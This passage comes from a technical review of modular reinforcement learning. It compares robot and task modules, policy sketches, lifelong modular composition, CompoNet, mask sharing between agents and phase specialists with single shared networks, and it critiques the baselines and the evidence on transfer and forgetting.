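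During training, the agent collects movements from every robot-task pair, runs each pair's data through its two modules, and adds up the errors across pairs before updating the weights. A robot module therefore learns from every task its arm performs, and a task module from every arm that performs the task. The learning method, guided policy search, first finds simple controllers for each pair and then trains the networks to copy the controllers' movements.

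With only three robots and three tasks, the modules can still learn too narrowly. A robot module may learn a different way to interpret the signals from each task module, and it would then fail with a task module it was not trained with. To discourage this, Devin and colleagues kept the number of values passed between the modules small and randomly set some of them to zero during training.

They tested zero-shot transfer by leaving one pair out. In one experiment, three simulated arms learned to reach for blocks of four colours, and the agent trained on 11 of the 12 pairs. In another, the arms learned to reach, push a block and insert a peg, and the agent trained on 8 of the 9 pairs. The table gives the remaining distance to the target at the end of an attempt, averaged over four test positions:

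| Pair left out of training | Random network | Right arm, wrong task module | Right arm, right task module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-link arm reaches for the black block | 1.27 | 2.04 | 0.17 |
| Four-link arm pushes the block | 1.31 | 1.17 | 0.29 |

The modules worked in pairs that had never trained together. But the baselines are weak, because a random network and a policy for the wrong task should both fail. A stronger test would have compared the modules with a single network that received a code for the arm and the task and trained on the same pairs. Each experiment left only one pair out of training, so the results give little evidence of how many pairs an agent can skip.

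A third experiment shows why zero-shot success and faster learning need separate scores. The combined modules failed when a three-link arm had to pull a drawer sideways, a combination of robot and task the agent had not practised. However, they were a very good starting point for further training, and the arm learned the task with a reward based only on the drawer's position. An arm trained from scratch made no progress with that reward, and it still learned more slowly when also rewarded for moving its gripper towards the drawer.

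Devin and colleagues built a good deal of prior knowledge into their method by separating observations about the robot from those about the task and assuming that the cost splits the same way. They trained every robot-task pair at the same time, so they did not test forgetting. They named simultaneous training as a limitation, since a company would need all its robots to be learning at once.

### Following a list of subtask names

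A policy sketch is a list of subtask names that sets the order of the sub-policies. In the crafting game that Andreas and colleagues used, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the sketch for fetching a gem has five steps. The names have no built-in meaning for the agent, but each one refers to the same sub-policy wherever it appears.

During training, the agent receives a reward only if it completes the whole task, and each sub-policy learns from the steps it controlled. The policy-gradient rule compares the reward with an estimate of the usual reward from a given state. Because a sub-policy such as "get wood" serves several tasks with different rewards, Andreas and colleagues made a separate estimate for each task. With a single constant for all tasks and states instead, the agent performed less than half as well after three million episodes.

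The agent starts with the shortest lists, because an untrained agent essentially never completes a task of four or five steps by luck and so would have no reward to learn from. It moves on to longer lists once its average reward on every current task reaches 0.8 out of 1. Within the current set, it practises most on the tasks it does worst.

Andreas and colleagues held out two four-step tasks, making a bed and making an axe, to test transfer. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

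| Agent | All tasks trained together | Held-out tasks, list given, no training | Held-out tasks, list hidden, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, one sub-policy per name | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Single network that receives the list | 0.49 | 0.01 | not applicable |
| Separate network for each task | 0.44 | not applicable | 0.01 |
| Option-critic, which finds its own options | 0.47 | not applicable | 0.42 |

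The single network had the same lists as the modular agent, so the lists alone cannot explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.01. That network completed only about half of its attempts even when it trained on every task, so it had far less skill to transfer. This partly explains the zero-shot gap. Option-critic received no lists and scored 0.42 on the held-out tasks, close to its 0.47 in ordinary training.

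In the last column, the modular agent learned to choose among its trained sub-policies instead of single movements, and it did as well as it did with the list. Once the sub-policies exist, the list seems to reduce the experience the agent needs without raising its final score. The lists may still have been essential earlier, because they determined which sub-policies the agent learned.

One of the two held-out tasks also overlaps with a training task. The steps for the axe, "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed", are exactly the first four steps of the gem task, which the agent practised. Only the bed requires a new order, with "get grass" followed by "use workbench". The zero-shot score of 0.77 therefore covers one new sequence and one that the agent had already practised as part of a longer task.

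The modular agent also learned faster and scored higher than the others in a maze and on a winding cliff path, where a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk. The agents trained on all the tasks in one run, so these experiments do not measure forgetting.

### Searching for the right combination

A home robot gets its tasks one at a time, often over years. If a single network learns them in sequence, each new task overwrites weights that older tasks need, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, built a modular agent for this situation. As in the robot and task pairs, several modules act together at every step, each passing its output to the next. The agent handles its tasks as follows:

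1. It trains a separate set of modules on each of the first few tasks, until it has four modules of every type.
2. For each later task, it freezes all the modules, tries every combination for ten episodes and keeps the best one.
3. It copies the chosen modules and trains the copies on the new task with PPO, leaving the originals alone.
4. It then updates the originals without any new practice, using stored experience from the new task and from every old task that shares those modules.

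This is one way to avoid the chicken-and-egg problem, because the modules don't change while the agent searches for a combination. Searching with frozen modules also favours combinations that need little retraining, which protects the older tasks. In the last step the agent learns only from stored data, so it can overestimate an action it has hardly tried and never discover the error. Mendez and colleagues therefore used batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions that are reasonably common in the data.

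The experiments tested the agent on 64 tasks in a small grid world. Each task combines one of four target colours, one of four obstacles or objects (such as a wall with a door, or lava) and one of four sets of controls, so the same command may turn the agent in one task and move it forward in another. With four modules of each type, searching all 64 combinations takes 640 episodes, or at most 40,960 steps, about 4% of the million steps allowed per task.

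Before the sequential test, an experiment checked whether the modules could be recombined. The agent trained on many tasks together and was told which modules each task needed. The modules then performed well in new combinations without further training, and they did better the more tasks the agent had trained on. The modular agent also learned much faster than a single network that received a code for each task's components, a fairer baseline than most in this field.

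When the tasks arrived one at a time, the modular agent learned new ones faster than networks that started from scratch, and it did not forget the old ones. This held even when it had to search for the combinations of modules itself, and when the early tasks shared components. When Mendez and colleagues gave it the combinations, its performance on old tasks improved as it learned later ones. Progress and compress, which first learns a new task and then distils it into a shared network, also learned faster than starting from scratch, but it forgot earlier tasks. Two other single-network methods for sequential learning did worse than starting from scratch.

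Network size does not explain the advantage over starting from scratch, since the modular agent had 86,350 weights and the 64 separate networks had 1,080,320. The comparison with the other sequential learners is less fair, because the two weakest methods had only 18,928 weights each, less than a quarter of the modular agent's total. Progress and compress had 70,282.

Mendez and colleagues ran two further tests that help separate the effect of the network from that of the training procedure. First, they trained the modular network with one of the weak methods, which replays old experience while it learns new tasks. The modular network did better than the single network had, but much worse than with the staged procedure. Second, they added their offline learning step to progress and compress, which does not use a modular network, and its performance improved greatly. Much of the protection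 against forgetting therefore comes from how the agent trains.

The results were more mixed on 48 simulated robot tasks, which combined four arms, four objects and three kinds of obstacle. The modular agent again learned fastest, over three seeds, but the old modules often produced such large motor commands on a new task that random exploration had no effect. Mendez and colleagues scaled the output layer down by a factor of 100 whenever the starting policy had no success. This let the agent learn every task but often removed the zero-shot ability. Performance on each task also dropped after the offline step and only partly recovered as later tasks improved the shared modules.

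Even the agent that searched for its own combinations started with much of the task structure. Its designers had fixed the three types of module, the order in which they connect, and the part of the observation each type receives. In the grid world, Mendez and colleagues also tried a version that passed the whole observation through the first module. It needed many more training tasks before it could handle new combinations, so part of the zero-shot success comes from the designers' choice of input for each module.

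CompoSuite, a larger benchmark by Mendez and others from the same year, has 256 tasks. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes each task as a combination of one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings and one of four objectives, such as pushing the object or placing it on a shelf. An agent with one module for each element would need 16 modules to cover all 256 tasks. Trying every combination of modules for ten episodes would take 2,560 episodes per task, four times as many as in the grid world. Mendez and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows.

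*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added recorded experience for the CompoSuite benchmark, so researchers can train different agents on identical data without running the simulator. The datasets contain about a billion steps, with a million per task in each of four versions. CompoSuite is a good test of whether an agent can recombine what it knows, but its designers built the tasks from separable parts. A high score would therefore not show that modules suit household chores that are harder to divide.

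### Freezing finished modules

An agent can also avoid forgetting by never changing a finished module. Progressive networks, introduced in 2016, add a new network for each task and connect it to the hidden layers of all the earlier ones, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) introduced CompoNet, which connects each new module only to the earlier modules' final outputs. Every module is the same size, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

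When a new task starts, the agent freezes its latest module and adds another. The new module receives the current state $s$ and the outputs $\Phi_j(s)$ of all the earlier modules, such as their probabilities for each action. It computes

$$\text{output}(s) = \sum_j w_j(s)\,\Phi_j(s) + u(s)$$

An attention mechanism computes the weights $w_j(s)$, which set how much each earlier module counts in the current state. A small network inside the new module produces the term $u(s)$, which can correct or replace the mixture. This network receives information from the earlier modules through a second attention mechanism.

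Suppose a home robot has two earlier modules and three actions. The modules give the actions probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture is (0.73, 0.10, 0.17). If this mixture suits the new task, the new module can leave it unchanged by learning $u = (0, 0, 0)$. If the second action is right, the new module can learn $u = (-0.6, 0.6, 0)$, which changes the probabilities to (0.13, 0.70, 0.17).

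When Malagón and colleagues gave the module one earlier policy that already solved the task and four that acted at random, it quickly put most of its weight on the useful one. When all the earlier policies were random, it ignored them and learned about as fast as a network trained from scratch.

They then compared CompoNet with other methods on three sequences of tasks: 20 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and different playing modes of the Atari games Space Invaders and Freeway. The agents had a million steps per task, and the researchers repeated each experiment with ten seeds. They scored learning speed separately from final success. If $A$ is an agent's average success rate while it learns a task, and $A_0$ is the rate for a network that starts from scratch, the transfer score is

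$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If the scratch network averages 0.4 and the other agent 0.7, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that earlier learning got in the way. In the table, each cell gives the final success rate over the whole sequence, followed by the transfer score:

| Agent | Robot arm | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoNet | 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.80 |
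| One network, fine-tuned on each task, with a saved copy per task | 0.37 / −0.21 | 0.99 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| One network, fine-tuned on each task, no copies | 0.03 / −0.21 | 0.44 / 0.73 | 0.15 / 0.64 |
| Progressive network | 0.41 / −0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| PackNet, which reserves part of one network for each task | 0.24 / −0.67 | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.31 |

The two fine-tuned agents learned in exactly the same way, so forgetting accounts for the whole difference between their success rates. In Space Invaders, the agent without saved copies lost more than half of its success rate to forgetting. Like any method that stores its old weights unchanged, CompoNet does not forget, but saving a copy of a network is simpler.

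The fine-tuned network with saved copies is therefore the most informative baseline, and its memory also grows in proportion to the number of tasks. It matches CompoNet on Space Invaders, where the tasks are variants of one game. CompoNet is clearly better on Freeway, where its transfer score of 0.80 also beats the 0.67 an agent would get by fine-tuning each task from whichever earlier task helped most. This is some evidence that CompoNet benefits from combining policies. When Malagón and colleagues removed the part that mixes the earlier policies' outputs, performance fell considerably on Freeway but hardly changed on Space Invaders.

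CompoNet showed very little transfer on the robot-arm tasks. Its score of 0.01 means that it learned about as fast as a network that started from scratch, while the other methods were slowed down by their earlier learning. The second ten tasks repeat the first ten, so the agent already had a suitable module for every task it had solved. The score may be low because CompoNet only transfers the policy. The networks that estimate Q-values and train the policy restart from random weights with every task.

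CompoNet must be given the start and identity of each new task, and the tasks must share the same actions and have similar observations. It also runs more slowly as it grows, because each module needs the outputs of all the modules before it. In theory, the total computation grows with the square of the number of tasks, but in tests with up to 300 modules it grew much more slowly than a progressive network's.

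Freezing also has a drawback for repair. If an engineer retrains module 3 to fix a fault, every later module that uses its output receives different input. Those modules were trained on the old output, so they might fail on tasks unrelated to the fault.

### Learning what each module should represent

Successor features let an agent estimate how well old policies would do under a new reward, but somebody has to choose the features, such as cups delivered and spills cleaned. In *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023) used modules that learn the features instead. Each module has its own memory, computes its own features, and predicts how much of them the agent will encounter in the future. The agent learns features whose weighted sum matches the reward it receives.

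In one test, the agent practised collecting one of four types of object at a time, then had to collect or avoid several types at once without further training. The modular agent did about as well as an agent with hand-designed features and better than a single network that had to learn its own features, apparently because the modules had learned features that still worked in new combinations. On a task that rewarded all four types, the modules' reward prediction error was 0.012, compared with 2.55 for the single network, although the two had been about equally accurate in training.

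Performance fell sharply when Carvalho and colleagues let the features and predictions depend on all the modules at once, so keeping them separate was essential. This agrees with the grid-world test by Mendez and colleagues and with the steering task that macaques also learned, where the advantage came from limiting what each module could use.

The benefit did not extend to every task. All the agents did worse when they had to avoid objects, and in a visually more varied game none did well at it. In a third game, the agents had to combine skills for avoiding monsters, avoiding traps and moving with limited sight. The modular agent and the single network with successor features both reached the goal about 75% of the time in the larger room, against 60% for agents without successor features, so the modules added nothing there beyond the gain from successor features. In the collecting tasks,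 each training task rewarded a single type of object, which indicated how to divide the work among the modules. The agent also received a list of how much each type was worth.

DeepMind's stacking robot had less guidance about what each module should do. *Compositional Transfer in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) trained a set of low-level controllers shared by the robot's seven tasks, which ranged from reaching for a block to stacking it and moving away. An attempt at stacking also involves reaching and lifting, and because the method is off-policy, data from one task can train the controllers for another.

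Wulfmeier and colleagues report that, in a week-long experiment on a physical robot, their method needed much less data than strong baselines and reached better final performance. They also report that it helped with tasks that arrived in sequence and reduced interference between tasks without removing it. The robot experiment is valuable because most other evidence on transfer comes from simulation. However, the robot gained from sharing data as well as controllers, and a single network could also use shared data.

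### Sharing modules between agents

Recent work has concentrated on how an agent with a large library decides which modules are worth reusing. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) addresses this choice for an agent that learns tasks in sequence. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025) present MOSAIC, a method for a group of agents that each learn a different task and can request skills from one another.

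All the agents hold the same network and never change its weights. Each agent learns a mask, which determines which of the network's connections are switched on for its task. The agent learns a score for every connection and keeps those with a score above 0. A mask takes up little space, and it works in any agent because they all have the same network.

To find useful masks, an agent summarises its task as a list of numbers. It calculates these by comparing 128 recent samples of states, actions and rewards with a fixed set of reference points that all the agents share. It sends this summary to the other agents, which reply with their own summaries and current rewards. The agent requests another agent's mask only if their tasks are similar enough and the other agent is doing better. The second condition matters because poorly trained agents often produce similar summaries even when their tasks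 are different.

The agent combines the masks with a weighted average of their scores. If its normalised return is $r$ and it receives $K$ masks, its own mask starts with a weight of $0.5 + 0.5r$ and each of the others with $0.5(1-r)/K$. An agent with a return of 0.2 that receives two masks gives its own a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. If a connection has a score of 0.4 in its own mask and −0.9 and 0.1 in the others, the average is 0.24 − 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the connection stays on. The agent then continues training, adjusting the weights and its own mask.

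Nath and colleagues tested mask sharing on 28 tasks in which the agent must find its way through a branching tree of images. The tasks used four unrelated sets of images, each with seven trees of increasing depth. In the deepest trees, a random agent has less than a one in a hundred million chance of finding the reward. Agents that shared masks failed on 2 of the 28 tasks, while agents that learned alone failed on 18. The total return was 26.0 with sharing and 9.6 without. On 14 navigation tasks with sparse rewards, agents that shared masks performed about 2.3 times as well as isolated agents.

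The agents on shallow trees succeeded first, and their masks then helped the agents on deeper trees, so the group worked through the tasks from easy to hard without anybody setting the order. In the sketch experiments, Andreas and colleagues had to set that order themselves.

MOSAIC also needs less advance information about how tasks are related than the other designs, because its agents estimate similarity from their own experience. The tasks made this easier, since tasks in the same image set look alike and tasks in different sets do not. With MOSAIC, agents learned faster and solved tasks that an isolated agent could not. These are not zero-shot results, because each agent continues to train after it receives a mask, and they do not test forgetting, because each agent has only one task.

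The method is less suitable for repair. Before an agent adds a new batch of masks, it merges the previous ones into its own mask. This saves memory, but an engineer can no longer remove or replace a single borrowed skill. The main baseline, agents that learn alone, is also weak because those agents have nothing to transfer. Nath and colleagues report that MOSAIC also beat methods that share one set of weights among all agents, which is a more demanding comparison. Still, the 2.7-fold gain on the image trees measures the benefit of sharing over not sharing, and a single large network trained on all 28 tasks might have achieved much of it.

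## Comparisons with equal training budgets and network sizes

Most transfer experiments don't compare modular agents with a single large network that learns the same tasks from the same amount of experience. In studies that do, modular agents clearly perform better on some tasks, but in several cases their advantage disappeared when researchers enlarged the single network or changed how it processed its input.

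### One policy or several for a task with phases

Loussouarn and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using tasks that pass through a known schedule of phases. A home robot that tidies in the morning, mops at noon and fetches the post in the evening has such a schedule. They proved that one policy can act as any set of specialists. The converse also holds, because fixing the phase input of a shared policy at $m$ gives a specialist for phase $m$. The two designs can therefore produce the same behaviours, and any gap between them in an experiment must come from learning.

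All the agents learned with PPO. The shared policy received the phase and a clock showing how much of it had passed. The multi-head network had a separate output layer for each phase, a design intermediate between the shared policy and the specialists. Every agent had the same total number of training steps, so with 20 phases each specialist got a twentieth of the total. Each specialist trained alone, starting its phase from a fresh random state, so it never saw the state that the previous specialist would leave. In the tests, the environment ran through whole cycles without resets.

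In the main environment, two airborne platforms, 18 to 20 km up, provide phone coverage over a square 300 km wide. In each phase, two of the square's 25 cells become hotspots with many users, and the platforms earn reward by covering users. In the second, the agent has to hold a pendulum at an angle that changes with the phase. The third is a 9 × 9 grid where the goal and the walls change.

### Settled gain against handoff cost

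Loussouarn and colleagues divide each phase of $T$ steps into two parts. For the first $L$ steps, the reward still depends heavily on where the previous phase left the agent. After that the agent has settled. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the phase that the early part takes up, which is about $L/T$ when the discount is close to 1. The settled gain $G$ is how much more reward per step the specialists earn in the late part. The handoff cost $K$ is how much less they earn in the early part. Specialists do better in a phase when

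$$(1-\lambda)\,G > \lambda\,K$$

Suppose specialists earn $G = 2$ more reward per step once settled but $K = 5$ less during the first 100 steps of a phase, and let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the phase taken up by those 100 steps. In a phase of 500 steps, $\lambda = 0.2$, and the specialists' average advantage per step is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0.6$. In a phase of 200 steps, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the average becomes $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 5 = -1.5$. The two agents earn the same reward when $\lambda = G/(G+K) = 2/7$, a phase of 350 steps.

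The inequality follows from averaging the reward over the two parts, and it holds wherever the boundary between them lies. It is useful for prediction only if an engineer can estimate $L$, $G$ and $K$ before comparing the agents. The researchers tried this for the platforms. A platform moves at most 3 km per step in each horizontal direction, so it can cross the square in 100 steps, which gives $L \approx 100$. They guessed that $G$ and $K$ would be similar, since both arise mainly when one or two platforms miss a hotspot. Specialists should then win when $\lambda$ is below one half, which means phases longer than about 200 steps.

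The rankings changed at about that length. With 20 phases of 100 steps, the shared policy earned 31.75 per step and the specialists 20.88. At 200 steps, the specialists (31.90) and the multi-head network (32.26) were slightly ahead of the shared policy. The specialists earned 42.36 against the multi-head network's 34.15 at 500 steps, and 45.76 against 33.16 at 2,000 steps. The pendulum results followed the same pattern with much smaller differences. These results support the rule well, but only roughly, because the prediction rested on a guess. If $K$ had been twice $G$, the predicted crossover would have been 300 steps.

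Handoffs alone don't explain why the shared policy's reward fell as phases got longer. Longer phases should have raised every agent's average, because the trip to a new hotspot takes up less of the phase. The training procedure may be responsible. Each PPO update used 2,048 consecutive steps from each of eight simulations, which covers a full cycle of twenty 100-step phases but only about one 2,000-step phase. Unless the eight simulations were at different points in the cycle, the shared network was learning one long phase at a time and could forget the others in between. Specialists can't forget in this way, so part of their lead may come from the order of the training data. The pendulum results count somewhat against this explanation, because there each update covered only a quarter of a 1,000-step phase and the shared policy still came close to the specialists.

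### Wider and deeper shared networks

Twenty specialists have many more weights than one shared network of the same width, so Loussouarn and colleagues also trained larger shared networks. The table gives the reward per step on the platforms, with 20 phases of 500 steps and three seeds. The weight counts are rough estimates from the layer sizes.

| Agent | Weights (millions) | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
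| Shared, 2 layers of 256 units | 0.15 | 27.06 |
| Shared, 2 layers of 512 units | 0.56 | 24.27 |
| Shared, 4 layers of 256 units | 0.41 | 29.51 |
| Shared, 6 layers of 256 units | 0.68 | 29.04 |
| Shared, 8 layers of 256 units | 0.94 | 23.30 |
| 20 specialists, 2 layers of 256 units each | 2.8 | 42.34 |

Widening the shared policy hurt its performance, while deepening it helped a little at first and then hurt. Even after 20 million training steps, the shared policy reached 30.10, while the specialists reached 43.33 with only 5 million steps in total, or 250,000 each.

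This is strong evidence that the specialists' lead doesn't come from size alone, but the comparison isn't fully matched, because even the largest shared network had only about a third of the specialists' weights. Loussouarn and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists store far more and that deep PPO networks are often unstable. All the agents also used the same learning settings, which may not suit a much larger network.

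They then looked for the cause in the shared network's gradients. A phase's gradient is the direction of weight change that would improve performance on that phase. If the gradients for mopping and tidying pointed in opposite directions, an update that helped one would damage the other, but the combined update would have harmed at most 2% of the phases. The gradients were nearly perpendicular. An average of 20 perpendicular directions points only slightly along each of them, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$. The measured cosine was 0.195 with 20 phases, down from 0.675 with two. The researchers call this gradient dilution. It would explain why PCGrad and CAGrad, which remove conflicts between gradients, raised the shared policy's reward only from 25.54 to 28.87 and 28.05 respectively. But they measured the gradients on equal amounts of experience from every phase, so the test could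 not detect forgetting from one update to the next.

Copying the specialists into one network also failed. Loussouarn and colleagues trained a shared "student" to reproduce the specialists' action probabilities, and its reward was 12.95. A larger student reached 27.73, still below the 30.10 of a shared policy that learned directly. They proved that some shared policy matches the specialists, but training did not find it even with the specialists' action probabilities as targets. When they instead pretrained one policy that could not see the phase, copied it into all 20 specialists and continued training, the reward fell from 46.37 to 13.44. A similar warm start improved specialists in some of the grid-world tests, but an engineer can't assume that a general policy is a good starting point for a module.

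### Ten specialists for one job

Specialists perform much worse than a single policy when their tasks are the same. Loussouarn and colleagues gave the pendulum ten phases and varied how far apart the ten target angles were. Each agent had 5 million training steps, so each specialist had 500,000. The rewards are penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

| Separation of the targets | Shared policy | Multi-head network | Specialists |
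|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all identical) | −1.37 | −2.79 | −6.01 |
| 0.25 | −2.19 | −2.59 | −5.11 |
| 0.5 | −3.98 | −3.84 | −3.98 |
| 0.75 | −2.67 | −2.69 | −2.61 |
| 1 (as far apart as possible) | −1.69 | −1.64 | −1.60 |

With identical targets, all ten specialists had to learn the same skill, each from a tenth of the data. They matched the shared policy only when the researchers raised the total to 20 million steps, or 2 million per specialist, which was four times as much experience as the shared policy needed. The same applies to the home robot with the worn wheel motor.

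Results should be compared only within each row of the table, because moving the targets also changes how hard the pendulum is to balance. Specialists do far worse when the phases are alike and only slightly better when they differ. But on the platforms, they did much better even at the smallest budget. How much data a specialist needs depends on the task, and only a trial run can determine it.

### The trap at the handoff

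Loussouarn and colleagues also built a two-phase grid. In the first phase, the agent can go to a goal worth 1 or to a "safe" goal worth less. Choosing the goal worth 1 is short-sighted, because a wall appears when the second phase starts and permanently cuts the agent off from that phase's goal.

An agent that plans for both phases should take the safe goal when

$$\gamma^{T_0}\big[V(\text{safe}) - V(\text{tempting})\big] > F(\text{tempting}) - F(\text{safe})$$

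where $F$ is the reward collected during the first phase, $V$ is the value of starting the second phase from each place, and $T_0$ is the length of the first phase. Say a robot earns 10 for spending the phase in the study and 9 for spending it in the hall, but the study door then locks. The next phase is worth 8 from the hall and nothing from the study. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a phase of 100 steps, the later reward counts for $0.37 \times 8 \approx 2.9$, which is more than the 1 the robot gives up, so it should go to the hall. If the phase lasted 300 steps, the later reward would count for only about 0.4, and an agent with this discount would be right to choose the study.

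When the safe goal was worth 0.9, the shared policy chose it in 96% of episodes and the multi-head network in 98%. The specialists chose it in 10% and walked into the trap in the other 90%. More training would not have helped, because the first specialist's reward ended with its own phase. The specialists failed because of how they were trained, not because they were separate. A module would have an incentive to choose the safe goal if its reward included the value of the state it left for the next module, as in the auctions where each winner sells the next state to its successor.

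Training each specialist from the states in which the others actually finish is a partial remedy, because the preceding specialist still gets no reward for finishing in a better state. On the platforms, this training reduced the specialists' reward from 46.35 to 36.69.

To measure directly how much the handoff reduces performance, Loussouarn and colleagues tested trained agents under two conditions without changing their weights. In one, the agent began the second phase where the first had left it. In the other, they moved it at each boundary to a random cell from which it could reach the goal. They used three maps, with phases of 100 steps split into two halves, so $\lambda = 0.5$.

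| Map | Start of the phase | Settled gain $G$ | Handoff cost $K$ | Specialists minus shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal in both phases | Carried over | −0.038 | 0.045 | −0.041 |
| Same goal in both phases | Reset | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Wall with one gate | Carried over | 0.075 | −0.062 | 0.068 |
| Wall with one gate | Reset | 0.077 | −0.068 | 0.073 |
| Closed wall | Carried over | −0.075 | 0.084 | −0.080 |
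| Closed wall | Reset | 0.010 | −0.002 | 0.006 |

With the closed wall, the specialists' whole deficit came from the states they inherited, because it disappeared when the experimenters reset them. $G$ is meant to describe a settled agent, but it is negative there too because an agent stuck behind a wall never settles. With the gate, $K$ is negative because the specialists did better than the shared policy even in the early part of the phase. $K$ also reflects how well each agent does its job, so it is a poor measure on its own of how much the handoff hurts. The difference between the carried-over and reset rows is a better measure. It shows that the handoff set the specialists back relative to the shared policy by about 0.086 per step with the closed wall but only 0.005 with the gate.

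The result on the map with the same goal in both phases is harder to explain. The specialists lost about 0.045 per step to the handoff there, although nothing changed at the boundary. Perhaps some of them kept repeating a useless move until a reset.

A shared policy can handle difficult transitions between phases of a task. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to fly a simulated two-armed spacecraft to a tumbling piece of debris, grip it by friction and stop its rotation. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials without being given the debris's mass. Engineers normally use a separate controller for each of these phases, and such systems are most fragile at the moment of contact.

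The researchers still had to account for separate phases when training a single policy. The arms need to be still during the approach and active during gripping, and simply adding up the rewards for each phase taught the policy neither behavior cleanly. The researchers used a signal that changes smoothly with distance to the target to switch between the two sets of rewards and suppress arm movements at long range. They also had to split each safety limit that covered several phases, because a single version had almost no effect in the phase that needed the most precision. They compared the policy with model-based controllers, so the results don't show how a team of learned specialists would have done.

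### Do modules learn different jobs?

In all of these tests, a person assigned each specialist its phase. Many modular agents have to learn the division of labour themselves, and they do it poorly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, 2022) trained about 20,000 small models on artificial problems with a known structure. In the simplest, the model receives two numbers and the label of a rule, and each rule combines the numbers with different weights. The division should be easier to learn here than from rewards, because in supervised learning the model is given the right answer every time.

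They compared a monolithic network with three modular ones, each with as many modules as there were rules. In the ordinary modular network, every module outputs an answer and a confidence, and the network weights the answers by confidence. In the second, the gate that sets these weights receives only the rule label, so the numbers can't affect the weights. In the third, they fixed the gate so that each rule always used its own module.

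The network with the fixed gate performed best most often, both on familiar data and on data unlike the training set, and its lead was largest with many rules. The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one by a small margin, but the monolithic network was sometimes better when there were few rules. The learned gates often "collapsed", leaving some modules unused while others handled several rules. This got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32, even though specialisation would have been most valuable with many rules.

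The fixed gate corresponds to Devin's robot and task modules, the sub-policies with subtask names, and the phase specialists. The good results of these methods are weak evidence about agents that have to discover their own modules. For the fixed gate, Mittal and colleagues also knew how many rules there were, which designers seldom know.

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why specialisation is difficult. The study uses linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, trained by gradient descent from small random weights. In the data, each object has features that other objects share, such as size, shape and colour, and a unique index. A network can use either the features or the index to get the right answer during training, but only the features help with new objects.

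Three two-valued features give eight possible objects. A network must train on all eight to learn from the index, but to learn from the features it needs only enough objects to tell the three features apart. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91%. A network that learned the feature part separately would therefore usually handle all eight objects after training on four.

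Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary network never learns the features separately from the indices, because gradient descent learns patterns that run through the whole dataset, and the strongest pattern mixes the two. Giving each kind of output its own module removes part of the mixing. Removing all of it also requires dividing the inputs so that one module receives only features. If any index information reaches that module, it fails to specialise.

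They also tested image networks on rows of three handwritten digits. Each network had to name the individual digits and give the whole number, from 0 to 999, as a single label. A split network, with separate layers for the two kinds of answer, generalised well on the individual digits, while a single network of the same total width did not. Both halves of the split network saw the whole image, which should not have been quite enough according to the theory, so the proof's conditions may be stricter than practice requires. The benefit of splitting is still consistent with the steering and successor-feature experiments, where modules helped because designers restricted what each one could see.

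Designers can also train modules to specialise without choosing their roles. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of an image classifier into four groups of units. For each image, all groups except the one with the strongest response output zero. Two extra terms in the training objective reward a clear winner for each image and an even spread of wins across images. Without the second term, one group could win on every image.

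After training, the choice of group was much more informative about the image's class. The information rose from 0.036 to 0.649, where 0 means none and 1.39 is the maximum for four groups. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 57.84% against 58.77% for the ordinary network. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, often went to the same group. The groups have to compete during training. When all of them stayed on while the network learned, they still appeared to specialise, but accuracy dropped in tests that kept only the winner on.

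Repair depends on what happens when one group fails, which Rossigneux and Haroun tested by switching off each group in turn. In the second of the three layers they studied, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that the group usually handled and by 11.4 points on all the others, a gap of 11.0. An ordinary network divided into arbitrary groups had almost the same gap, 10.6. In the third layer, the gap was 18.2 for the modular network and 6.8 for the ordinary one, so the groups there had specialised. But the other classes still lost 9 points, so changing one of these groups would disturb the rest of the system.

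### Layers of experts in Atari agents

*Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest attempt to test whether several modules are better than one. It puts a mixture-of-experts layer into two Q-learning agents, the deep Q-network and an improved version called Rainbow. The layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a learned gate that sets how much of the input each expert receives. The agents were trained on 20 Atari games with five seeds.

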